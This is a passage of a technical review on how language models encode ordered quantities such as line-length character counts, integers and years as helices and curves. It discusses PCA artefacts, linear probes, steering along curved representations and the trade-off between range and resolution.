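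A test of whether the curves are helices measured how the averages rotate around the centre of the plane of the first two components. In Llama, 99.2% of the steps from one count to the next turn the same way, by 1.94 degrees on average, and the best-fitting period is about 155 characters. The figures for Qwen are nearly the same.

This test is weaker evidence for a helix than it appears, because a plain parabola would also pass it. Let t run from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at its end, and place each count at

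$$\left(\cos \pi t,\ \cos 2\pi t\right).$$

These points lie on the parabola y = 2x² − 1. They rotate around the origin in one direction, through 270 degrees in total, or about 1.8 degrees per character on a line of 150 characters. Fitting a steady rotation to them gives a period of roughly 170 characters. Any broad bend that spans the whole line can therefore produce a period close to the line width. Repeating the measurement at other widths would show whether Llama has a fixed period of 155 characters or a bend that stretches to fit the line width.

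The third component provides better evidence for a helix. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that two components of Llama's averages rotate while a third rises almost steadily with the count. Together, the three hold 96.8% of the variance in layer 5, close to Sinii and Balagansky's figure. An ideal helix accounts for 69% of the variance across individual tokens. However, Todd and colleagues used probes trained to find a sine, a cosine and the count itself, which favours a helix.

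Todd and colleagues also ran the causal test that Sinii and Balagansky left out. Removing the three components made Llama's line breaks miss the right width by much more, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then fine-tuned Llama to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where lines should break. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But copying only the fine-tuned model's helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9. Llama depends on this subspace to break lines, but a cleaner helix alone barely helps, so the fine-tuning must have improved something else as well.

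*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports that bracket depth and table columns replicate the curve for character counts in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, but its evidence points to something closer to a line. For both quantities, the first principal component captures over 90% of the variance among the averages for each value, more than it would capture for a semicircle. In Gemma-2-2B, the bracket result mostly separates depth 0 from all other depths, because the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and two clusters will always appear to lie on a line. The probe for bracket depth reached at least 99% accuracy on its training examples but only 53% to 57% on new ones.

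Bassi and Tomar's table columns differ from Haiku's, which trace a seam, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Bassi and Tomar used averages for nine columns while Gurnee and colleagues plotted probe weights. Two or three components explained 90% of the variance for indentation, and one to four did for table rows, depending on the model. For the order of magnitude of numbers in web text, it took four or five components, and the averages followed no clear order, even though a linear probe reached an R² of 0.54 to 0.69. Several dimensions are therefore not enough to establish an orderly curve, and researchers also need to check that neighbouring values lie next to each other.

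Two further studies suggest that curved counts also occur outside line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct must end a sentence after a set number of words, it uses the same geometric pattern that earlier work had found in a frontier model. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with about 30 billion parameters and found that small counts form clean, well-separated trajectories, while the averages for neighbouring large counts lie three to six times closer together. This resembles the way Haiku's features widen. A linear probe could recover the count even when the model answered incorrectly.

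### Earlier curves in GPT-2

Researchers had observed both the helix and the ringing before anyone studied line breaks. GPT-2, released in 2019, marks each token's place in the text by adding a learned vector, one for each of 1,024 positions. In 2023, Adam Yedidia examined these vectors in a post titled *GPT-2's Positional Embedding Matrix Is a Helix*. Gurnee and colleagues count his findings among the earliest observations of ringing and of a rippled helix in a language model.

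Studying GPT-2's position vectors avoids some of the problems with averages. The vectors are part of the model's weights, so they can be examined without averaging over contexts, and no other property of the text can vary along with the position. GPT-2's architecture doesn't require neighbouring positions to have similar vectors. The model could have learned any 1,024 vectors, so the helix must have come from training.

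Engels and colleagues found another early curve in the activations of GPT-2 small, for the years of the twentieth century. Their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, also describes the circles for weekdays. When Modell and colleagues replotted the years in three dimensions, the curve bent like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues note that colours ordered by hue and dates of the year have a similar shape.

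The order of the years along this curve has a rank correlation above 0.99 with the calendar, but years on a straight line would have an equally high correlation, so the evidence for the bend is the three-dimensional plot. Unlike Haiku, which distinguishes large character counts less finely than small ones, GPT-2 spaces later years farther apart than earlier ones.

### Integers: a straight axis and several circles

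The evidence for a curve for integers comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark first gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, every integer from 0 to 360. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the activations after the first layer and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

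They also found a straight component. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rises roughly in proportion to the number. When they included larger numbers, it jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J encodes three-digit numbers differently. To combine the two patterns, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number a as

$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

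where the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix C gives each of the nine terms its own direction in the residual stream. With a single circle this would be an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four, the number moves along one straight axis while it goes around four circles at different speeds. The circle for period 2 is really just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine term is zero for every whole number.

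This structure can place distant numbers closer together than near ones. Going from 40 to 50 completes whole turns on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, so only the straight axis and the slow circle separate the two numbers. Going from 40 to 45 leads to the opposite side of the circles for 2 and 10. If those two circles are large enough, 40 is closer to 50 than to 45.

The encoding of integers is therefore curved as a whole, but it includes a straight axis. A linear probe can read the number from that axis without using the circular components, which fits the high scores that Zhu and colleagues reported for numbers.

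Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fit by using it in place of the real activations. They ran the model on one addition problem, replaced the activation at the first number with either the real activation for a different number or one of several approximations to it, and measured how much the score for the new correct answer rose. The PCA version used nine components, the polynomial used the powers of a up to the ninth, and the circles-only version left out the straight axis. The table gives each approximation's effect in GPT-J as a percentage of the real activation's effect, with each method at its best layer. A figure above 100% means the approximation raised the score more than the real activation did.

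| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 (odd or even) | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix does clearly better than PCA. PCA captures as much variance as nine dimensions can, so the helix must capture the part of the activation that matters for adding. The polynomial does much worse, even though it includes the number itself and can bend smoothly, so a gently curving line can't replace the repeating waves.

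Two of the controls support the helix. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. Removing the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But the helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the encoding may contain further structure that the model uses for those tasks.

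The contribution of the straight axis is harder to determine. Leaving it out lowers the effect on addition only from 86% to 82%, but the slow circle can partly replace it. From 0 to 99, a sine wave with a period of 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself, so a fit can use either term to capture some of the same variation.

### Periods from decimal notation and ripples without a fixed period

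The integer helix and the character-count curve can look alike in a plot, and both oscillate, but for different reasons. The helix's periods of 2, 5 and 10 come from decimal notation, in which numbers such as 7, 17 and 27 share a last digit. That digit also determines whether a number is even and whether it is divisible by 5. These periods stay constant along the number line. The character count isn't written in the text, and the bends in its curve get longer as the count grows. Ripples like these arise, roughly speaking, when a model fits many distinguishable values into a few dimensions.

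Evidence for a fixed period is convincing only if the wave repeats within the range tested. A wave of period 10 repeats ten times between 0 and 99, but a wave of period 100 completes only one cycle, so it could equally be a single broad bend. The period of about 155 characters in Llama is ambiguous for the same reason. Kantamneni and Tegmark were cautious about such slow waves, and chose a period of 100 partly because our number system is decimal.

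Quantities with a natural cycle are a better test of the role of notation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama answers questions about hours, months and weekdays. Llama represents the sums it computes along the way with the periods of ordinary addition, which include 2, 5 and 10, rather than the periods of 24, 12 and 7 that one might expect. Probes trained only on addition problems could also steer the answers to all three kinds of question, so Llama seems to use the addition periods to answer them.

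Todd and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama on questions such as which month comes four months after June. At the layer where the model forms the sum, the average R² for fits with decimal periods rose by 0.23, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. However, copying the sharpened decimal waves back into the original model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. As with line breaks, most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning must have come from other changes.

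*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports similar peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 across several very different architectures, but a strong wave doesn't guarantee that a model separates numbers by their last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer, but separated the ten last digits about a hundred times less well on a standard measure. Numbers with the same last digit were so scattered in the LSTM that they overlapped with numbers ending in other digits. A clear pattern in the averages therefore needs a test on individual examples, like the classifier that locates Haiku's character count to within about five characters.

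## Why a linear probe can succeed on a curved encoding

A linear probe recovers Haiku's character count with an R² of 0.985, even though Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations curve through six dimensions. As with the semicircle, the probe needs only one direction along which the activations increase almost linearly with the count, and the bends in the other five dimensions don't affect its estimate.

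### A curve with 61% of its variance in one component

Let x be spread evenly from −1 to 1, and suppose a model places each value at the point

$$\left(\sin\tfrac{\pi x}{2},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\pi x,\ \tfrac{1}{3}\sin\tfrac{3\pi x}{2},\ \tfrac{1}{4}\cos 2\pi x,\ \dots\right).$$

The nth coordinate goes through n half-waves over the range, and its variance is proportional to 1/n², a pattern that the statistics of text can produce. These waves are uncorrelated, so they are also the curve's principal components. The first component holds 6/π² of the variance, or 61%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Capturing 95% takes twelve components, twice as many as for Haiku's character count.

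Now consider a probe that uses only the first component. The covariance between x and sin(πx/2) is 4/π², the variance of x is 1/3 and the variance of the sine is 1/2. The probe's score is therefore

$$R^2=\frac{(4/\pi^2)^2}{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac{96}{\pi^4}\approx 0.986.$$

The same calculation for the other components shows how little the variance of a component has to do with its value to the probe:

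| Component | Share of the curve's variance | Contribution to R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sine) | 60.8% | 0.9855 |
| 2 (cosine) | 15.2% | 0 |
| 3 (sine) | 6.8% | 0.0122 |
| 4 (cosine) | 3.8% | 0 |
| 5 (sine) | 2.4% | 0.0016 |
| 6 (cosine) | 1.7% | 0 |

The cosines contribute nothing because they take the same value at x and −x. The contributions of all the sines add up to 1, so a probe with access to the whole curve recovers x perfectly. On the evenly spaced semicircle, which has only one sine and one cosine, the best probe scores 0.986. Adding ripples to a semicircle can therefore raise a probe's score, even though the ripples make the encoding less straight.

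The sizes of the waves don't affect these scores. If the model shrank the first coordinate to a hundredth of its size, the probe could multiply that coordinate's weight by a hundred and predict x just as well. Real activations also contain noise, which the larger weight would amplify. A high R² therefore shows that the useful direction stands out from the noise, but not how much the averages vary in other directions.

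A probe with a score of 0.986 can also make large local errors. The best probe on the first component returns 0.81 sin(πx/2), which flattens out at both ends of the range. It returns 0.80 for x = 0.9 and 0.81 for x = 1. On a line of 150 characters, these two positions are 7.5 characters apart, but the probe's outputs for them differ by less than one character. A model that used only this direction would have trouble determining whether a short word still fits.

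### What a probe on the first few components computes

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved a more general result about such curves. They considered vectors whose principal components are sine and cosine waves of a quantity, with slower waves holding more variance. Their Proposition 4 limits the error of the best linear probe on the first r components. For a quantity with D coordinates and a very large number of evenly spaced values, it states that

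$$\varepsilon^2(r)\ \le\ \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D}-\frac{\sqrt{D}}{2}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here ε² is the squared error divided by the quantity's variance, so it equals 1 − R². V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, which is 2 for a date (D = 1) and π for a position on a map (D = 2).

The proof starts by noting that least squares cancels the sizes of the waves, as in the example above. This leaves a truncated Fourier series, which is the best approximation of x by a weighted sum of the r slowest waves. Its error is the part of x that requires faster waves.

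When there are several coordinates, a probe for one of them can't use most of the waves. A probe for latitude can use waves that run exactly north to south, but not those that run east to west or diagonally. Among the r slowest waves on a map, only about √r run in the right direction. This is why the squared error falls as r to the power −1/D, where D is the number of coordinates. For one coordinate, the bound is 12% with 11 components and 1.2% with 101. For two coordinates, it takes about 100 components to reach 12% and about 8,000 to reach 1.2%.

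These numbers are worse than the 1.4% error that a single component achieved in the worked example because Karkada and colleagues proved the bound for quantities that wrap around, such as the time of year. To recover x on a loop, the probe must reproduce a jump from 1 back to −1 where the ends meet, and smooth waves approximate that jump poorly. The best single wave on a loop predicts only 61% of the variance of x. An open range has no such jump, and in the worked example doubling the number of components eventually cuts the squared error about eightfold instead of halving it. The bound is quite pessimistic for dates on a timeline, which helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could order dates from so few components.

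Karkada and colleagues tested their prediction on the years 1900 to 2020, using word vectors they had trained on English Wikipedia. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others, varying the number of components. Each additional wave made the probe's estimates more accurate on the training years, and they report that the error fell as predicted. But the error on the test years rose sharply when the number of components approached 60.

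At that point, the probe has as many weights as training examples. It can match every training year exactly, but only by also fitting the random irregularities in their vectors, which often requires very large weights. Adding more components lowers the test error again, because many sets of weights then fit the training years and the method picks the set with the smallest weights. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, removes the peak.

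A linear probe's good fit to its training data is not evidence of a linear encoding when there are enough dimensions. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) point out in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* that a linear readout can assign arbitrary labels to linearly independent points. A probe could therefore perfectly fit the average activations for 150 counts in a residual stream with thousands of entries, even if the counts were shuffled. In their theory, the activations for each value form a cloud around their average, and a linear readout works more efficiently when these clouds are smaller and spread into fewer dimensions. A curve with small clouds can therefore be much easier to decode than a line with large ones.

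### Sine waves that PCA produces by itself

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake, by seeing waves in a PCA plot and concluding that the model uses them. PCA finds waves in almost any data in which similarity depends on distance. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) gives a short proof for the pixels of images, which applies equally to the average activations for successive values. Suppose the covariance c between two values depends only on the distance z between them. Multiplying the table of covariances by a sine wave gives

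$$\sum_z c(z)\sin(x+z+\alpha)=\left[\sum_z c(z)\cos z\right]\sin(x+\alpha).$$

Expanding the sine on the left also produces a second term, which vanishes because the contributions of z and −z cancel. The result is the original wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table. Principal components come from these eigenvectors, and the number in brackets is the variance along each one. When similarity declines smoothly with distance, slow waves have the most variance.

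This calculation ignores the ends of the range. For an open range, Karkada and colleagues derived the components for a similarity that decays exponentially, and found that they are still sines and cosines but with slightly shifted frequencies. Plotting any two of them against each other produces looping figures called Lissajous curves. Karkada and colleagues found such curves in their word vectors that represent years. The method that produced these vectors is based only on which words occur near each other, and it has no later layers that could use the ripples.

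Random drift can produce a curved encoding without any design. Suppose each of many thousands of neurons starts at a random level and takes an independent random step up or down whenever the quantity increases by one. Although no neuron oscillates, PCA of the resulting activations gives almost exactly the curve in the worked example, with alternating sines and cosines and 61% of the variance in the first component.

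Researchers in other fields have been misled by such patterns. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to genetic data from people across Europe and interpreted the gradients on the resulting maps as traces of ancient population expansions. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts that Novembre and Stephens later showed that similar gradients can arise without any expansion, as long as people who live near each other are genetically more similar. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) presents a version of PCA that corrects for this local similarity, because the wave patterns it creates can be confused with signs of specific migrations. In statistics, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the horseshoe-shaped curves that multidimensional scaling, a related method, produces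 from data ordered along a line.

In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) described the same problem as "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that patterns that seem simple and intuitive after dimensionality reduction can often mislead. According to the summary in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations can result from noise, from smooth variation over time or space, or from small shifts between observations. Each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance.

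This ordering helps identify waves that need an explanation other than smooth similarity. *From Neurons to Neutrons* examined a network trained on nuclear physics and found that its leading components for proton numbers separate even from odd. That is the fastest wave possible on whole numbers, so PCA would rank it last if similarity were smooth. The waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for integers also need another explanation. The broad bends of the character count look much more like what PCA would produce from smooth similarity.

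The bends in a PCA plot are real if the averages come from enough text, because PCA only rotates the axes and cannot bend a straight line. The plot doesn't show whether any later computation depends on the bends.

### Tests that separate a line from a curve

The simplest test is to measure the share of the averages' variance that lies outside their first principal component. Apart from noise, this share is zero for a straight encoding, and it is 39% for the curve in the worked example. To keep noise from counting as curvature, researchers can find the components using half of the texts and measure the variance along them in the other half. The test does not show whether the bend comes from the quantity itself or from something that varies with it, such as the length of a number.

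Another test of straightness is to leave out some values when fitting the probe. Leaving out values from the middle of the range, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with centuries, tells us little. Leaving out years at random, as Karkada and colleagues did, has the same limitation, though they designed their test to study decoding, not straightness. Leaving out one end of the range reveals more.

Such a test can clearly distinguish the evenly spaced semicircle from a straight line. A probe fitted to both coordinates of the semicircle using only negative values of x has an R² of 0.999 on those values, but it predicts 0.18 for x = 0.5 and −0.02 for x = 1. On a straight encoding, a probe fitted the same way would predict the remaining values correctly. In real models, failure at the far end could also mean that the model treats those values differently, as GPT-J seems to do with numbers above 100, so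 it helps to plot the averages as well.

Ringing also rules out a straight line. In Haiku, it appears in the responses to individual tokens as well as in similarities between averages. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly their classifier's output for each count responds, on average, at every other count. Each output responded most strongly around its own count, with two faint bands on either side. Most of these bands fall at counts where the classifier's task gives no reason to expect a stronger response.

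Tokenization can also raise the similarity between distant values. Google's Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 end in the same tokens. Karkada and colleagues found that this makes their activations similar, which produces bright bands at regular intervals in a table of similarities. A researcher who overlooked the tokens could easily mistake these bands for ringing. The levelling-off curve that would pass Cacioli's test shows that an encoding without ringing is not necessarily straight.

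### Following the curve or cutting across it

None of these tests shows whether the bend matters to the model's output. To test this, researchers can move an activation from one value to another either along the curve or straight across. If the encoding were straight, the two paths would be the same.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations in layer 28, near the end of the model, and they fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For every pair of answers, they replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along each path and averaged the output probabilities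 over 16 prompts.

The probability moved smoothly from each answer to the next along the curve, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, but jumped between answers that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single weekday, month, letter or age.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's normal output distributions, which form a curve of their own. The table gives the correlation with distance along the output curve:

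| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations of 0.999 are less striking than they seem, because distances along any two open curves with roughly equal steps are nearly perfectly correlated, even if one of the curves is a straight line. On each curve, the distance between two answers is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. The low correlations in the last column are more informative. They show that ages many years apart are hardly further apart in a straight line than ages fewer years apart, so the encoding of ages in this layer bends strongly.

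Moving activations between neighbouring values is a weak test of whether an encoding is curved. On a perfect circle of seven weekdays, the midpoint of the straight line from Wednesday to Thursday lies only 10% of the way in from the circle to its centre. For Tuesday to Friday, it lies 78% of the way in. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the output changes smoothly when activations are moved from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. It also reports curved PCA plots for age, temperature and other quantities in Llama. The smooth change shows that these activations influence the output, but between neighbours a straight path would probably work almost as well as a curved one.

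In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so the model had to infer the mean. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve.

Probes identified the correct mean out of nine with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's last-layer activations from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Going halfway along the straight line towards the average activations for 700 centred the predicted numbers on 500 but spread them far too widely, while following the curve kept the spread close to 100. Pushing along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 also distorted the spread. Changing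 direction gradually, from the probe for one mean to the probe for the next, kept the spread roughly constant, but only between 300 and 500.

The task does not require a curve, so the straight path's failure reflects how Llama encodes the mean. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the log-probability of a number y depends on the mean μ through the product yμ, plus a term that is the same for every y and cancels out. A model could therefore shift its predictions from 300 to 700 by moving the scores of all the numbers along one straight line, without changing the spread.

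Sarfati and colleagues report that a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs of larger means, which is a further sign of curvature. The comparison is fair only if the probe gets a new threshold for each pair, because the old threshold of about 325 would put 600 and 650 on the same side even if the encoding were straight. On a curve, the probe's direction also stops separating neighbouring values correctly. On a semicircle, for example, the direction that separates neighbouring values at one end puts the values at the other end in reverse order.

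When a straight path fails, the later layers may depend on the bend, or they may respond badly to any activation unlike those that occur naturally. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in their natural order, and the resulting paths bent in much the same way as the original curve. This strengthens the link between the curve and the output, but the search would also avoid unnatural activations if the later layers merely handled them badly. A useful control would push activations equally far off the curve in directions unrelated to the quantity. If those pushes disrupted the answers just as much, the failure of the straight path would be weak evidence that the model uses the bend.

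## Range and resolution: when a single axis is too short

A linear probe can recover Haiku's character count from a single direction, yet the model spreads the count over six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it does this because a single axis is too short. Their argument depends on a quantity's range, the span of values the model must represent, and its resolution, the smallest difference between values that the model can reliably tell apart despite noise.

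### Why 150 counts crowd a straight line

Suppose a model places counts along one axis, and neighbouring counts must lie at least δ apart to be told apart despite noise. N counts then need a length of at least (N − 1)δ, which is 4δ for five counts and 149δ for 150.

A long axis shrinks everything else the model has computed about the text, because the residual stream carries it all together and normalisation rescales the whole vector. Suppose the other information has length 1 and δ is 0.05. If the axis starts at zero, the count's component reaches 7.45 by the end of the line, and normalisation divides the whole vector by about 7.5, shrinking the other information to 13% of its size. Centring the counts on zero would halve the largest component, but the other information would still shrink to about a quarter of its size at both ends of the line.

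Normalisation also limits what a longer axis can achieve. It keeps only the direction of the vector, and a straight line seen from the origin covers less than 180 degrees, however long it is. A straight road across a plain likewise runs from one horizon to the opposite one and no further. The normalised counts therefore lie on at most half a great circle, and the 149 gaps between them share at most π radians:

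$$\frac{\pi}{149}\approx 0.021\ \text{radians}\approx 1.2^\circ.$$

Even 1.2 degrees is optimistic, because evenly spaced points on a line are separated by smaller angles towards its ends. With even spacing, the best choice of length leaves only about 0.4 degrees between the outermost neighbours. To reach 1.2 degrees everywhere, the model would have to widen the gaps between counts towards both ends, which makes the axis even longer.

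A curve can avoid this limit. Let θ run from 0 to 270 degrees over the 150 counts, and place each count at

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta\right).$$

Every point has length 1, so the count never overwhelms the other information. Neighbouring counts are 3.9 degrees apart, more than three times the limit for a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues make the more general point that, in more dimensions, the counts can keep similar lengths and still be well separated.

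### A shorter range in the same model

If a wide range makes an encoding bend, the encoding of a quantity with a narrow range should bend less. Haiku also tracks how many characters remain before the line reaches its full width, and Gurnee and colleagues studied this encoding for fewer than 40 remaining characters. Two principal components captured 92% of the variance, while the character count needs six to reach 95%. At about 90% of the model's depth, they also examined the characters remaining and the length of the next token, both from 1 to 15, and found only moderate curvature. They suggest that fewer dimensions are enough in these cases because the range is smaller.

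The comparison is only weak supporting evidence, because a short piece of any smooth curve looks flatter than the whole. The six-dimensional curve above needs five principal components to reach 95% of its variance, and the first two capture less than half. But if we take only 40 consecutive counts from that curve and run PCA again, two components capture more than 99%. Two components could therefore be enough for the characters-remaining curve even if both curves were equally tightly bent. Restricting the character count to 40 values and comparing the two curves over the same range would be more informative.

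The quantities also differ in other ways:

- **Layer.** The character count is already clear after layer 1, while the features that detect an approaching line end appear about a third of the way through the model.
- **Construction.** Three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, each contribute a nearly one-dimensional output to the characters remaining. Their sum is the two-dimensional curve, so its dimension may partly reflect how the model builds it.
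- **Use.** The model has to match the character count against line widths of up to 150, but it only has to compare the characters remaining with the length of a word.

Percentages of explained variance may not be directly comparable. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among the average activations for each character count, but only 82% of the variance among the weights of the classifier for those counts. Running PCA on one set of vectors rather than the other could therefore give a different dimension for the same quantity.

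Token length fits the argument less well. It runs only from 1 to 14 characters, yet Gurnee and colleagues found that three components capture just 70% of its variance in the embedding matrix, the table of vectors the model starts with. Some of the remaining 30% may come from other properties that vary with length, since long tokens tend to be different kinds of words from short ones. But token length may also need finer resolution, because the model sums token lengths to get the character count, and an error of one character on every token would quickly accumulate. If so, we need to consider the ratio of range to resolution, not just range, to predict how much an encoding bends.

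### What the measured errors imply

The argument assumes that the model must distinguish neighbouring character counts, but Haiku is far from doing so after layer 1. The classifier for the 150 counts has a typical error of about five characters. If the errors follow a normal distribution with that spread, a decoder choosing between two neighbouring counts would be right only 54% of the time. The counts would have to be almost 7 characters apart for it to be right 75% of the time, and more than 16 apart for 95%.

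At that level of noise, a line of 150 characters holds between 10 and 23 distinguishable values, depending on how reliably they must be distinguished. Half a great circle can fit 23 values spaced 8 degrees apart, or 10 values spaced 20 degrees apart. The limit of 1.2 degrees would therefore matter only at a precision that the model doesn't reach in this layer.

The linear probe gives a second way to check the argument. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the counts multiplied by the square root of 1 − R². If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be 43.3 characters, and an R² of 0.985 would give an error of

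$$43.3\times\sqrt{1-0.985}\approx 5.3\ \text{characters}.$$

This is nearly the same as the classifier's error. But the counts in the test text can't have been spread evenly, because only the wider lines reach high counts. If each width contributed the same amount of text, the standard deviation would be 33.3 and the probe's error would be about 4.1 characters. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how the counts were distributed for either measurement, so the comparison is only approximate.

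Under both assumptions, one direction predicts the count about as well as a classifier that can learn a separate direction for each of the 150 counts. The classifier is at some disadvantage because it is trained to name the exact count rather than to keep squared errors small. But we would still expect it to do clearly better if the other five dimensions made the count much easier to resolve.

One possible explanation is that the counting itself is inaccurate. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads estimate the count by multiplying the number of tokens by their average length, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. If the result is five characters too high, the model places the activation five characters too far along the curve, and reading the curve more precisely would still give the wrong count.

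The results for separate layers fit this explanation, because the estimate improved with more counting. Predictions from five important heads in layer 0 had an R² of 0.93, while predictions from 11 heads in the first two layers had an R² of 0.97, which reduces the typical error by about a third. Researchers could test the explanation directly by checking whether the activations for one count scatter mostly along the curve, which would suggest errors in counting, or mostly away from it, which would suggest noise from other features.

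Bending can still be useful when it doesn't completely separate neighbouring counts, because it can reduce the typical error. The residual stream in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 entries. If a vector of that size is normalised and the other features act like random noise, their typical size along any one direction is 1/64. If the count may take up a tenth of the vector's length, a straight axis from −0.1 to 0.1 gives a typical error of about 12 characters. The six-dimensional curve above, shrunk to take up the same tenth, reduces the error to about 2 characters.

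Haiku's error of five characters lies between the two, but this means little because Anthropic hasn't published the size of Haiku's residual stream and real features don't interfere like random noise. The example shows that an axis could be too short even if a model never has to distinguish 141 characters from 142. In Haiku, however, the linear probe's low error suggests that the curve extends far enough in at least one direction to overcome the noise.

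Two further points could support more of the original argument. The errors come from an early layer, and Haiku sharpens the count in later layers, so its final resolution may be finer. The errors are also averages over the whole line, whereas the decision to break a line depends on accuracy near its end. Measuring the error at each count, just before the model compares the count with the line width, would show how much resolution it has for that decision.

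### Compressing the scale instead

A model can also fit a wide range onto a short axis by giving less room to values that rarely occur. Neuroscientists have studied this strategy as part of **efficient coding**, the hypothesis that the senses transmit as much information as possible with limited resources. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2012) examines how to distribute a fixed number of neurons over the possible values when each neuron responds to a limited range of them and the total firing rate is fixed.

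The same calculation works for an axis of fixed length L. Let p(s) be the frequency of the value s, and let x(s) be its position on the axis. The slope x′(s) is the length that the axis devotes to each unit of the quantity around s. With the same noise everywhere, doubling this length halves the error in s. When the noise is small, maximising the information that the axis carries amounts to solving

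$$\max_{x}\int p(s)\,\ln x'(s)\,ds\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\int x'(s)\,ds=L.$$

A little extra length at s raises the first integral by p(s)/x′(s) per unit of length added. In the best arrangement, this gain must be the same everywhere, because otherwise the model could do better by moving length from a value with a small gain to one with a large gain. So x′(s) is proportional to p(s), and because p sums to 1 over all values,

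$$x'(s)=L\,p(s).$$

A value that occurs twice as often gets twice as much room. If the frequency is proportional to 1/s between 1 and some maximum M, then x′(s) is also proportional to 1/s, and adding up these lengths from 1 to s gives

$$x(s)=L\,\frac{\ln s}{\ln M}.$$

This spacing is logarithmic, and the typical error grows in proportion to s. Psychologists call this pattern Weber's law. The smallest difference people notice between two weights or two brightnesses is roughly a constant percentage of their size.

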